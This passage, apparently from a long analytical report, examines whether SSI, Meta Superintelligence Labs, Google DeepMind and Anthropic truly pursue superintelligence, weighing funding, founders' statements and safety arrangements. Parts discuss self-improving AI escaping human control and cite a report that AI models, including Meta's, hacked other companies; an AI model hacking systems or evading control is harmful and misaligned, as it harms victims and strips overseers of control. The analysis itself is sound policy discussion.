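SSI announced itself in a few short paragraphs on its website. The statement describes superintelligence as "within reach" and building a safe one as the most important technical problem of our time. SSI calls itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, "with one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A straight shot means working directly towards superintelligence without selling weaker systems along the way. The statement doesn't define superintelligence. Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024), based on an interview with the founders, described the aim as systems that far surpass human capabilities, which is close to the ordinary meaning.

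The founders also promised no distraction from "management overhead or product cycles", and a business model that would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. They did not explain that model, and Hetzner (2024) pointed out in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* that it was unclear how they would cover their costs and earn investors a return, or whether they would cap profits as OpenAI then did. Having no customers would remove one source of pressure, but SSI could still face pressure from its investors.

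The statement most relevant to SSI's motives is its plan to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ...". SSI expresses no reluctance about moving fast, but its commitment is conditional, since capability work would have to wait whenever safety work fell behind. However, SSI gives no measure of either, and it also says that it approaches the two "in tandem", which is hard to reconcile with safety staying ahead. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the condition has ever slowed it down.

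The meaning of "safe" was also unsettled. According to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*, Sutskever said at the launch that it meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies should aim for AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought this might be easier to build than AI that cares only about people, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs and only a very small fraction would be human. Sutskever conceded that caring about sentient life might not be the best criterion.

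### Refusing to sell products, and refusing to sell the company

At its founding, SSI matched the hypothetical company described earlier, which refuses to sell any product until it has built superintelligence. Nobody who only wanted a profitable software business would have set it up this way, so its stated intent is unusually clear.

SSI's lack of a product has other possible explanations. The founders might have wanted well-funded freedom to do basic research, or they might have planned to sell the company itself. Meta's 2025 offer to buy SSI tested the second explanation.

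Sutskever turned down Meta's offer. Gross, then chief executive, left on June 29 and joined Meta's new superintelligence division. Sutskever replaced him, and Levy became president. Sutskever wrote in the announcement, quoted by The American Bazaar, that SSI was flattered by the interest from buyers but was "focused on seeing our work through". He later told Patel that SSI had been raising money at a valuation of $32 billion when Meta made its offer, and that Gross "in some sense said yes". Sutskever said that Gross gained money he could use soon and that nobody else from SSI went to Meta. He has a reason to tell it this way, because outsiders had asked why a chief executive would leave if the research was going well.

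Sutskever probably gave up more by turning down Meta than by publishing the founding statement, and his refusal makes a quick sale an unlikely motive. He may have been holding out for a higher price. He could also have kept pursuing superintelligence inside Meta, so the refusal is better evidence that he wanted to pursue it on his own terms than that he wanted to pursue it at all. Gross's departure doesn't suggest that he lost interest in superintelligence, since he joined another company that says it is building it.

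### Who paid for it, and why

SSI raised $1 billion in its first funding round, in September 2024, from investors including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global and Sequoia Capital. The investment was in cash, not cloud computing credits, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024). SSI, which had ten employees at the time, would not disclose its valuation, but Business Day (2024) reported that it was $5 billion, citing sources close to the matter.

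By early February 2025 the company was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*. Eleven days later Fortune (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that the valuation had passed $30 billion and that Greenoaks Capital Partners would lead the round with $500 million. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, dates the round to April 2025 and says it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. SSI then had about 20 employees, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe Superintelligence*, and it had published no research.

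The chipmaker Nvidia made the third investment in July 2026. Nvidia (2026) called it "substantial" without giving an amount, and eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) put it at $5 billion. If that is right, SSI has raised about $8 billion in all. There was no new public valuation. Other investors include Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

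Investors can back SSI without wanting superintelligence, or even expecting it. To use invented numbers, if a fund saw a 5 per cent chance that SSI would one day be worth $2 trillion and a 95 per cent chance that it would be worth nothing, the expected value would be $100 billion, about three times SSI's 2025 valuation. The fund might also profit if a larger company bought SSI, as Meta offered to do. Business Day described the first round as a bet on exceptional talent, and Reuters attributed the interest in the second to Sutskever's record and SSI's unusual approach. Sequoia Capital's *Safe Superintelligence* page does repeat the company's sentence about one goal and one product, but that is weak evidence that Sequoia shares the goal.

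Nvidia had another reason to invest in SSI, which needs the kind of chips Nvidia sells. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) said SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. The investment is slightly better evidence about SSI's ability than about Nvidia's motives, since Nvidia said it had "rare access" to SSI's secret research before investing, though it also had an incentive to praise a company it was investing in.

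The founders had claimed that their investors were "aligned" with the goal. Globes, without naming a source, reported an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If the report is accurate, SSI's protection from commercial pressure is weaker than the founders promised. Still, a founder who wants superintelligence may only need investors who want a return, because they will fund the attempt if they like the odds.

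### Sutskever reconsiders the straight shot

In the November 2025 interview, Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He said the plan still had merit because companies that sell products have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, while SSI could avoid this and come out only when it was ready.

He said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He argued that reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it, and that most people who work on AI can't imagine the future systems either. He expected that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety, and governments and the public would want to act. Over the previous year he had come to place more importance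 on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, which he said might affect SSI's plans.

Patel also argued for gradual release on different grounds. Aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason why superhuman AI should be an exception. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. His position is close to OpenAI's 2023 case for gradual release. It also weakens SSI as evidence, because the company had stood out for refusing to sell anything early. Asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that it was concentrating on research and the answer would "reveal itself".

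The product had changed too. Sutskever now described a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a very eager student that knows little at first and learns programming or medicine on the job. He agreed when Patel summed this up as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how. Such a system would not be superintelligent in the usual sense at release, since an AI that hasn't yet learned medicine is no better than the best doctors. It might become so later, because, as Patel pointed out, many copies could learn different jobs at once and pool what they had learned, which people cannot do.

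Sutskever guessed that a system able to learn as well as a human, and then to become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. He expected other companies' methods to improve for a while and then "peter out", and said that nobody yet knew how to build such a system. So by his account, SSI did not yet have the capacity that Chalmers's argument requires. Its founders were clearly willing to build superintelligence, though that is easier to declare when it is still years away.

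### What SSI has shown by late 2026

In the 29 months from its founding to November 14, 2026, SSI released no model, product, research paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026). Its staff had grown to just over 50 by then, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Little else about its work is public.

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor in SSI, said that the company was about to launch its first model. Globes also reported speculation by unnamed experts that SSI had found a way for a model to keep learning after training by changing its weights as it reads. That would fit what Sutskever had told Patel, but no launch followed and SSI confirmed nothing. FutureSearch gave a 5 per cent chance that SSI would release or announce anything before the end of the year. Its longer forecast gave a 42 per cent chance that SSI would still have shown nothing by the end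 of 2028, which it considered the most likely outcome. FutureSearch nevertheless rated SSI the most credible challenger among the new laboratories founded by well-known researchers.

SSI's main news of 2026 was an investment from Nvidia that gave it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. SSI said the investment would multiply its compute by ten within twelve months, and wrote, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

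SSI's decision to scale follows from what Sutskever had said eight months earlier. Patel had told him that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that larger companies need much of their compute to serve customers and split the rest among many projects. He also argued that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computer. No experiment used to develop the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed more than 64 chips of 2017. He said SSI had enough compute to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was correct, but that building the best possible system would take much more. The decision to scale suggests that SSI has convinced itself, though outsiders other than Nvidia have had nothing to examine.

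### Why a worried founder would start another developer

Sutskever founded SSI to build superintelligence as fast as safety allows, despite his fears about it. He had helped write OpenAI's 2023 warning about superintelligence, as Firstpost recalled when SSI launched. In 2025 he told Patel that "the whole problem is the power" and that it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he did not know how.

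The choice makes sense if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, because a careful group without customers may do it more safely than a hurried one with products to ship. Anthropic's founders, who also left OpenAI, reasoned similarly. The Superalignment team's trouble getting chips at OpenAI somewhat supports this argument, since SSI has no products that need chips. Sutskever's own account is more modest. He told Reuters that he had found "a mountain that's a bit different" from the one he had been climbing, and he described SSI to Patel as an attempt to be "a voice and a participant".

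Sutskever also has a technical reason. Today's models need far more examples than people do, and they often fail to apply what they have learned in new situations. He suspects that the same weakness makes alignment hard, because a model's grasp of human values may also fail when circumstances change. If so, a single discovery about how to generalise reliably would make AI more capable and easier to align, and nobody could do that safety research without advancing capabilities. He said it was too early to know.

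When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial", as quoted by Hetzner. This fits badly with the idea that the world needed a more careful developer. The statement was probably a courtesy to former colleagues, but his other public statements may also be partly courtesy or salesmanship.

The main objection to SSI is that it adds a competitor to a field that already had too many for safety. It attracts money and researchers, and its progress gives others a reason to hurry. Scott Alexander made the same complaint about the founding of OpenAI. Sutskever's description of the industry supports the objection. He told Patel that when one company makes an advance, the others scramble until they have something similar. He thought a breakthrough from SSI would show rivals "that something different is possible, and that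 is information", even if it didn't show them how to copy it. Secrecy limits the damage, but announcing that the research is worth scaling already reveals a little of that information.

Whether SSI does more good than harm depends on quantities that nobody knows. As an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent without SSI, that SSI has a 5 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, and that the risk would be 10 per cent if it did. SSI then lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point. If the extra competition raises the risk by slightly more than half a point in the other 95 per cent of cases, that benefit disappears. A small company that is unlikely to win could therefore cancel out the benefit of its caution by speeding up the race only a little.

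Sutskever doesn't expect a single winner, which arguably weakens the case for SSI. He told Patel that several such systems would probably appear at about the same time, and that things could go well for quite a while if all of the first few cared about people or sentient life. In that case, one more careful developer would not make up for a careless one. SSI would have to influence the others by sharing its methods or persuading them, and so far it has published nothing for them to use. Sutskever also predicts that companies will come to agree on safety as AI grows more powerful, but if he is right, they might become careful even without SSI.

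Even if founding SSI was a mistake, it shows that Sutskever's fear of superintelligence did not stop him from trying to build it. The fear may even have been part of his motivation, if he started the company because he did not trust others to be careful enough. As long as capable researchers reason like this, warnings about the danger could increase the number of developers.

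## Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta was almost twenty years old and depended on advertising revenue when its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, adopted the goal of building very advanced AI. OpenAI and SSI had that goal from the start. Because Meta already had Facebook and Instagram to improve and enough money for a wide range of projects, commercial motives could explain most of what it has done to pursue superintelligence.

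### From general intelligence to superintelligence

In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence, release it responsibly as open source and make it widely available. An AI company that "open-sources" a model usually publishes its weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. He told The Verge that he had no short definition of general intelligence but that Meta needed it for the products it wanted to build. He also thought stating the goal was important because many of the best researchers want to work on ambitious problems.

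In spring 2025, Meta's new family of models, Llama 4, fell short of expectations, according to Fortune, and critics accused the company of publishing test scores that made the models look more competitive than they were. Meta repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest version. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers had "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but Meta did not. Important Llama researchers had also left for competitors.

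On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that he would do what it took for Meta to lead. He had raised the goal from general intelligence to superintelligence just as Meta was falling behind with ordinary models, which gave the company a reason to announce a more distant goal whether or not he believed in it. But he would also have had reason to overhaul the company that summer if he really wanted superintelligence and saw that Meta was not going to build it.

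### The new division

Zuckerberg put all of Meta's work on large models into one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It included the Llama teams, the AI product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group. He added a new laboratory, later known as TBD Lab, to develop the next generation of models.

Alexandr Wang became chief AI officer and head of the division. He had founded Scale AI, which prepares the data that developers use to train models, and Meta had just paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of it. The shares carried no votes, according to PPC Land, a trade publication about digital marketing. Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of the software site GitHub, joined to run AI products and applied research. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*, pointed out that Wang is not a computer scientist and that the choice might be unpopular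 with Meta's researchers, many of whom had already left.

Zuckerberg also named eleven recruits. According to his descriptions, seven came from OpenAI, where they had helped create GPT-4o, o3 and other models. Two came from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a start-up that makes voice assistants.

The figure usually quoted for their pay, signing bonuses of up to $100 million, is poorly sourced. It comes from Sam Altman, who was losing staff to Meta and had a motive to make the offers look mercenary. Goldman described offers of that size as rumoured. OpenAI's reaction is better evidence that the offers were very large. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it felt as if someone was "breaking into our home", and the company began adjusting its own pay to keep people.

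The memo's only deadline was a rough one. Zuckerberg wanted the new laboratory's models to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", which meant catching up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He set no deadline for superintelligence. He also argued that Meta's structure let it act with "vastly greater conviction and boldness" than others. Because Zuckerberg controls Meta, the motivation there that matters for Chalmers's argument is largely his.

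### What a slogan would have cost

Neither the division's name nor the merging of its teams is strong evidence that Meta was serious about superintelligence. A company using the word only to impress investors and recruits could have chosen the same name, risking little more than some ridicule if its models stayed poor. Merging the teams was more disruptive, because reorganisations slow people down and drive some of them away, but Meta had just had an embarrassing release and would probably have reorganised anyway.

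The Scale deal is harder to explain as publicity, because much of the $14.3 billion looks like the price of getting Wang, and Meta could have hired a spokesman for less. Meta still owns the shares, so part of the cost is reducible in CSET's sense, meaning that Meta could recover it over time. But the shares were at risk of losing value from the day Meta bought them. Zuckerberg's memo praised Scale for helping to develop almost all the leading models, which means that its customers were largely Meta's rivals, and the deal gave them an obvious reason to take their data elsewhere.

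If Meta's goal was only a slogan, the money it paid the recruits was lost, because it cannot resell a researcher. Still, these sums were small for Meta. Goldman put Meta's advertising revenue at more than $40 billion a quarter, so the Scale stake cost about a month of advertising revenue. Even if all eleven recruits got $100 million each, which is unlikely, the total would have equaled two or three days of that revenue.

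Meta therefore seems to have had some serious aim when it spoke of superintelligence. The evidence is much less clear about whether it wanted superintelligence or a chatbot as good as ChatGPT, because a company that wanted either would have tried to hire the people who made GPT-4o. Meta's failed bids are also ambiguous. It tried to buy both SSI, which had no product and whose only declared goal was safe superintelligence, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine.

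### What "personal superintelligence" means

In the memo, Zuckerberg called his vision "personal superintelligence for everyone". He explained the phrase a month later in a public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", but gave no examples and said the improvement was slow so far. He envisioned everyone having a superintelligence that knew them well and helped them reach their goals, make things, have adventures and be better friends. Glasses that see and hear what the wearer does would become people's main computers. People would spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting", which they already do on Meta's apps.

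Zuckerberg contrasted this with the view of unnamed others in the industry, who he said wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". A year later, OpenAI promised everyone a "personal AGI" and rejected total automation, so the two companies' language has become more similar.

Zuckerberg defined superintelligence in neither the memo nor the letter. "Personal" describes who would direct it and for what purpose, but doesn't specify how capable it would be. Fortune explained the memo's term as AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks, which is weaker than the usual meaning. Much of what the letter describes wouldn't require even that, since software can help someone be a better friend without exceeding human abilities. But AI that improves itself and discovers things "that aren't imaginable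 today", which the letter also describes, would have to be close to superintelligence in the usual sense.

The letter also qualified the open-source promise of January 2024. Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, treated this caution as the news in the letter. For a time afterwards, Meta offered its new models only as a service and did not release their weights.

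Caution is one possible reason for that. Another is that a company spending billions to catch up may not want to give its work to competitors. When Zuckerberg announced in August 2026 that Meta would resume open releases, he said it was because the new division was now "up and running", and did not say that the safety concerns had been resolved. This makes the commercial explanation somewhat more likely, though he also reserved the right to release only "some" models.

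### A vision or a product pitch?

Critics found that the letter lacked substance. On the day it appeared, Goldman (2025) asked in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’* why such a well-funded pitch felt so underwhelming.

Zuckerberg tried again a year later with a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reported that a publicity campaign for Meta's view of AI, including paid advertising, had already begun. According to PPC Land, the essay uses the word "superintelligence" 55 times and never uses "advertising", and its only dollar figure is a $50,000 bonus for teachers near a data centre in Louisiana. PPC Land also noted that Zuckerberg called invention, not automation, the great contribution of superintelligence, while Meta's largest AI system automates advertising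 campaigns and brings in revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the future he imagined as mainly good for Meta.

Zuckerberg's own examples support the critics' case. His agent monitors his sleep and plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends. Even his more ambitious examples often fall short of superintelligence. A tutor "with a PhD in every subject" would know more than any person alive, but would only match human experts in each subject.

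The best evidence that Zuckerberg means something stronger is what he wrote about self-improving AI. He argued that once AI systems can improve themselves, any developer that doesn't give such a system a substantial amount of compute will fall behind. Meta and its allies should therefore build enough compute to use what they must on self-improvement "to remain competitive", while committing the significant majority to people's own goals. Someone who only wanted to sell assistants and glasses would have little reason to plan for this, and even less to announce it, since it alarms people. Like OpenAI's automated researcher, the plan involves self-improvement, the mechanism that I. J. Good thought would produce superintelligence.

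Zuckerberg also showed little of the dread found elsewhere in the industry. He wrote that he did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". Sutskever and the founders of OpenAI had to explain why they were building something they feared, but Zuckerberg mostly denies that the technology is so frightening, as long as everyone has it.

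### The balance of power

His case for safety depends mostly on that proviso. Zuckerberg argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but that justice would be fairer than it is today if everyone had one. Similarly, almost no computer would be safe if only one person had a superintelligence for hacking, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses. He wants many systems, each loyal to its user, that check one another as competing interests do in a democracy, because people's values conflict and no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone.

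The lawyers are a good example because litigation is roughly symmetrical, and each side's lawyer can answer the other's. Other dangers lack this symmetry. If a thousand people have an AI that can design a pathogen and one of them uses it, the other 999 can't cancel the attack by having the same AI. Zuckerberg acknowledged that there are few precedents for judging biological risk and proposed controlling physical materials, speeding up cures and adjusting the strategy if harmful cases emerge. PPC Land noted separately that access might be broad but unequal. The essay's proposal allows for this, since people who want more compute would bid for it at auction.

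Self-improvement is the hardest case for the theory, as Zuckerberg partly recognised. He suggested that a self-improving system might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence from the same power supply, and so outweigh everyone else combined. He proposed giving people most of the compute, but by his own figure that may not be enough. If developers gave 10 per cent of their compute to self-improving systems and 90 per cent to personal agents, and only the self-improving systems became a hundred times more efficient, those systems would have about 92 per cent of the effective compute. With 1 per cent of the original compute, they would still have about half. His proposal works only if developers pass each efficiency gain on to everyone's agents almost immediately, and he did not explain how they would ensure that.

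Zuckerberg also argued that people won't trust an agent with their private affairs if it acts against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. Widespread use does expose faults, but an agent can become popular because it handles recipes and calendars reliably, without anyone learning how a far more capable system would behave. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI, pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked what made Meta think that anybody could control something exponentially smarter (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

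Zuckerberg did offer one institutional check, under which Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. But the review covers releases, and he had described the most dangerous scenario as a developer training a powerful model and keeping it for itself.

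### Turnover and the 2026 models

The division changed repeatedly after its creation. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from it but spared TBD Lab. A month later Yann LeCun, the founder of FAIR, who had long doubted that language models lead to human-level intelligence, announced that he was leaving to start a company. In 2026 Zuckerberg laid off 8,000 employees across Meta and moved 7,000 others to new AI teams, according to Chandler's *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (2026). The News International, citing Reuters, reported in *Meta’s top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026) that the product head of "AI for Work", a part of that restructuring, left in June, within months of her appointment.

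Some of the expensive recruits left too. Andrew Tulloch, known as one of the best-paid employees in the technology industry, had joined TBD Lab from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. In *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Albergotti (2026) reported in September that Tulloch was leaving, having waited until Meta launched its new models and assistant. His reasons were unclear. Meta was still hiring from competitors. In *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, Fried (2026) reported that the company hired Metz in August, though he had rejoined OpenAI only that year. People who move this often between companies with similar aims are probably still interested in those aims.

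The new models are called Muse. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, and in August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. It also promised to publish the weights of a version of the more powerful Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). In September it released a personal assistant, also called Muse, which reached the top of Apple's App Store. Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in October. In November, its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presented Muse Ember, a low-cost model for routine work that agents do repeatedly.

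Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that Meta had reached the frontier with Muse Wonder. He said this a little over fifteen months after the memo, so he roughly met his deadline. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) includes some outside support for the claim. The testing company Artificial Analysis found "a material jump in intelligence over previous Meta models", and Vals, another tester, ranked Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other benchmarks.

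Meta's spending produced capable models, and Meta is now one of the companies whose motives matter to Chalmers's argument. It was also using the word "superintelligence" in its marketing. In January Zuckerberg told investors that 2026 would be "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence", and Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the October models as "a major leap" towards it. Customers could buy a better version of the assistant for $20 or $100 a month. Chalmers had in mind something stronger than a subscription assistant that improves each year, though Meta could be selling assistants now and still be working towards that stronger system.

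### Wang's warning

On 22 November 2026 Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity did over the next year would have great consequences. He was responding to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had announced that the company's model Claude had been used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang concluded that intelligence was no longer the obstacle. He said that models would clearly be able to automate all of AI research, and that what remained was "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*).

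Wang then said he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". That leaves room for a constrained kind, which is roughly what Zuckerberg had proposed in August. But Wang found it "equally hard" to imagine people keeping control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter and more capable than humans in every field, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). He did not limit this doubt to unconstrained systems. Such a system would meet or far exceed the ordinary definition of superintelligence, so either "personal superintelligence" means something much weaker, or Meta is pursuing something its own AI chief thinks may be uncontrollable.

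Wang also criticized as "lazy thinking" the industry's belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem left is to build it safely. Four months earlier, Zuckerberg had written in the Wall Street Journal that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). A developer who shares Wang's view can't argue that superintelligence is coming regardless, and so has to defend building it at all.

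The post drew more than 8 million views in half a day. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it madness and wanted elected officials to stop the leading developers from handing control to machines. The conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings the country needed, and the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence.

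Wang replied that "this path is not inevitable" and that he was proud of Meta's work on safety. He cited the company's decision to delay Muse for months, and Zuckerberg's call for all developers to devote the vast majority of their compute to serving people rather than to self-improvement. The delay was a real sacrifice, since it held back a product that turned out to be very popular. But Zuckerberg had rejected a coordinated industry-wide slowdown, and his proposal on compute still allows Meta to use as much compute for self-improvement as it needs to keep up. Wang did not propose that Meta stop. In Chalmers's terms, he sounded reluctant, at least about the most extreme systems, while continuing to run a laboratory that Meta had set up to build superintelligence.

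## Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceXAI: similar aims in different words

OpenAI, SSI and Meta all say that they are building superintelligence. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (which Elon Musk founded as xAI) are also at or near the frontier. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists the work of all four, along with OpenAI's, under "critical pathways". Of the four, only Microsoft names superintelligence in its official statement of what it is building, and it restricts the kind it wants. The other three write about benefiting humanity, a safe transition or understanding the universe. The stated goals of these four companies are therefore much weaker evidence that they want superintelligence than OpenAI's are.

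### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's website once named AGI as the company's long-term aim, but its later mission statement, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", does not mention AGI.

Until April 2023, Google had two large AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. DeepMind worked fairly independently, while Google Brain was closer to Google's products. Several Google Brain researchers had helped invent the transformer. Less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged the two laboratories as Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. He told staff that the merger would help them build more capable and more general AI faster.

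The merger fits the aim of building AGI, since two separate laboratories would compete for the same chips and duplicate each other's work. But Google also needed to protect its search business from ChatGPT, and it would probably have merged the laboratories for that reason alone. The merged laboratory then built Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot.

Hassabis's personal history is better evidence. In 2010 most AI researchers regarded AGI as a slightly disreputable subject, so he risked his reputation by founding a company to build it, and few investors were interested. That makes his statements more believable than those of executives who adopted the term once it helped them raise money. He usually defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, and in 2025 he thought it was roughly five to ten years away.

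Google has been less clear about what it won't build. From 2018 its AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, but it removed the list in February 2025. Google DeepMind also has a safety framework that sets conditions for models with dangerous abilities. Neither document limited how capable Google's systems may become.

### The paper on routes past AGI

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by fourteen Google DeepMind researchers including Legg, examines what might come after AGI. It defines AGI as AI about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build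 an ASI and ask it for the answer.

The paper's definition of AGI is therefore weaker than Hassabis's. The paper quotes his suggestion that a "true test" would be whether an AI could arrive at general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. A median human could not pass that test either, so a system could meet the paper's definition and still lack something Hassabis thinks important.

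The paper describes four routes from AGI to ASI. Developers could give AGI more computing power, discover a different kind of AI, combine many AGIs into a collective, or have AI systems improve AI. The routes are compatible, and growth in computing would help with most of them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that growth by multiplying three yearly trends. Each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, developers would have the equivalent of ten billion times as much computing, enough to run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy they can run today.

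One of those trends, spending, depends directly on how much developers want to continue. If budgets stopped growing, better algorithms and chips would still make a given AI task at least four times cheaper to run each year, or about a million times cheaper after a decade. Progress would therefore slow but not stop, unless developers also gave up looking for better algorithms and chipmakers stopped improving chips.

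*From AGI to ASI* analyses these routes without announcing ASI as Google DeepMind's target, though it describes AGI as a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations. Its research agenda would still help anyone pursuing ASI. For instance, the paper warns that progress could stall because nobody knows how to test general ability above the human level, and it proposes research on such tests. Developers could use the tests both to forecast progress and as training targets. A laboratory that only wanted to warn governments would also need them, so the agenda reveals little about motive.

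The paper cites Chalmers in a passage on deliberate slowdown. It says that accidents, regulation and public backlash could make further scaling politically or commercially impossible even if it remained technically possible. It also says that competition between states pushes the other way, because states that refuse powerful technologies tend to lose influence to those that adopt them, whatever the effect on human welfare. Almost all the resistance to scaling in that passage comes from outside the laboratories, and developers appear mainly as authors of safety policies that allow for a pause.

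### "Powerful AI" at Anthropic

Anthropic tends to avoid the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he disliked "AGI" because of its science-fiction baggage and the hype around it. He preferred "powerful AI", by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such a "country" was likely if the existing trend continued for another year or two.

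The phrase may describe something as ambitious as "superintelligence", though it sounds more modest. One such system would match the best humans without being far beyond them, but Genewein and colleagues count millions of them working together as a single ASI if the collective performs well enough. Amodei also discusses a world in which AI is better than everyone at everything.

Anthropic's stated mission is to ensure that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Like OpenAI's, it does not strictly commit the company to building anything. Amodei's personal website is more direct, describing Anthropic as "dedicated to building AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and safe".

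Amodei clearly wants the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he began as a biologist, hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected his family and himself. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up that work. He soon saw serious risks as well, and says he faced a "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all".

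The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in 2023, is the organisational step that best fits the company's mission. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the number of directors they can choose grows over time to a majority of the board. They are therefore better placed to restrain the business than the OpenAI Foundation, whose funds depend on OpenAI's share price. In autumn 2026 Anthropic also began working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Both arrangements make it easier to object to what Anthropic builds, but they don't give the company a reason to build less.

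### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

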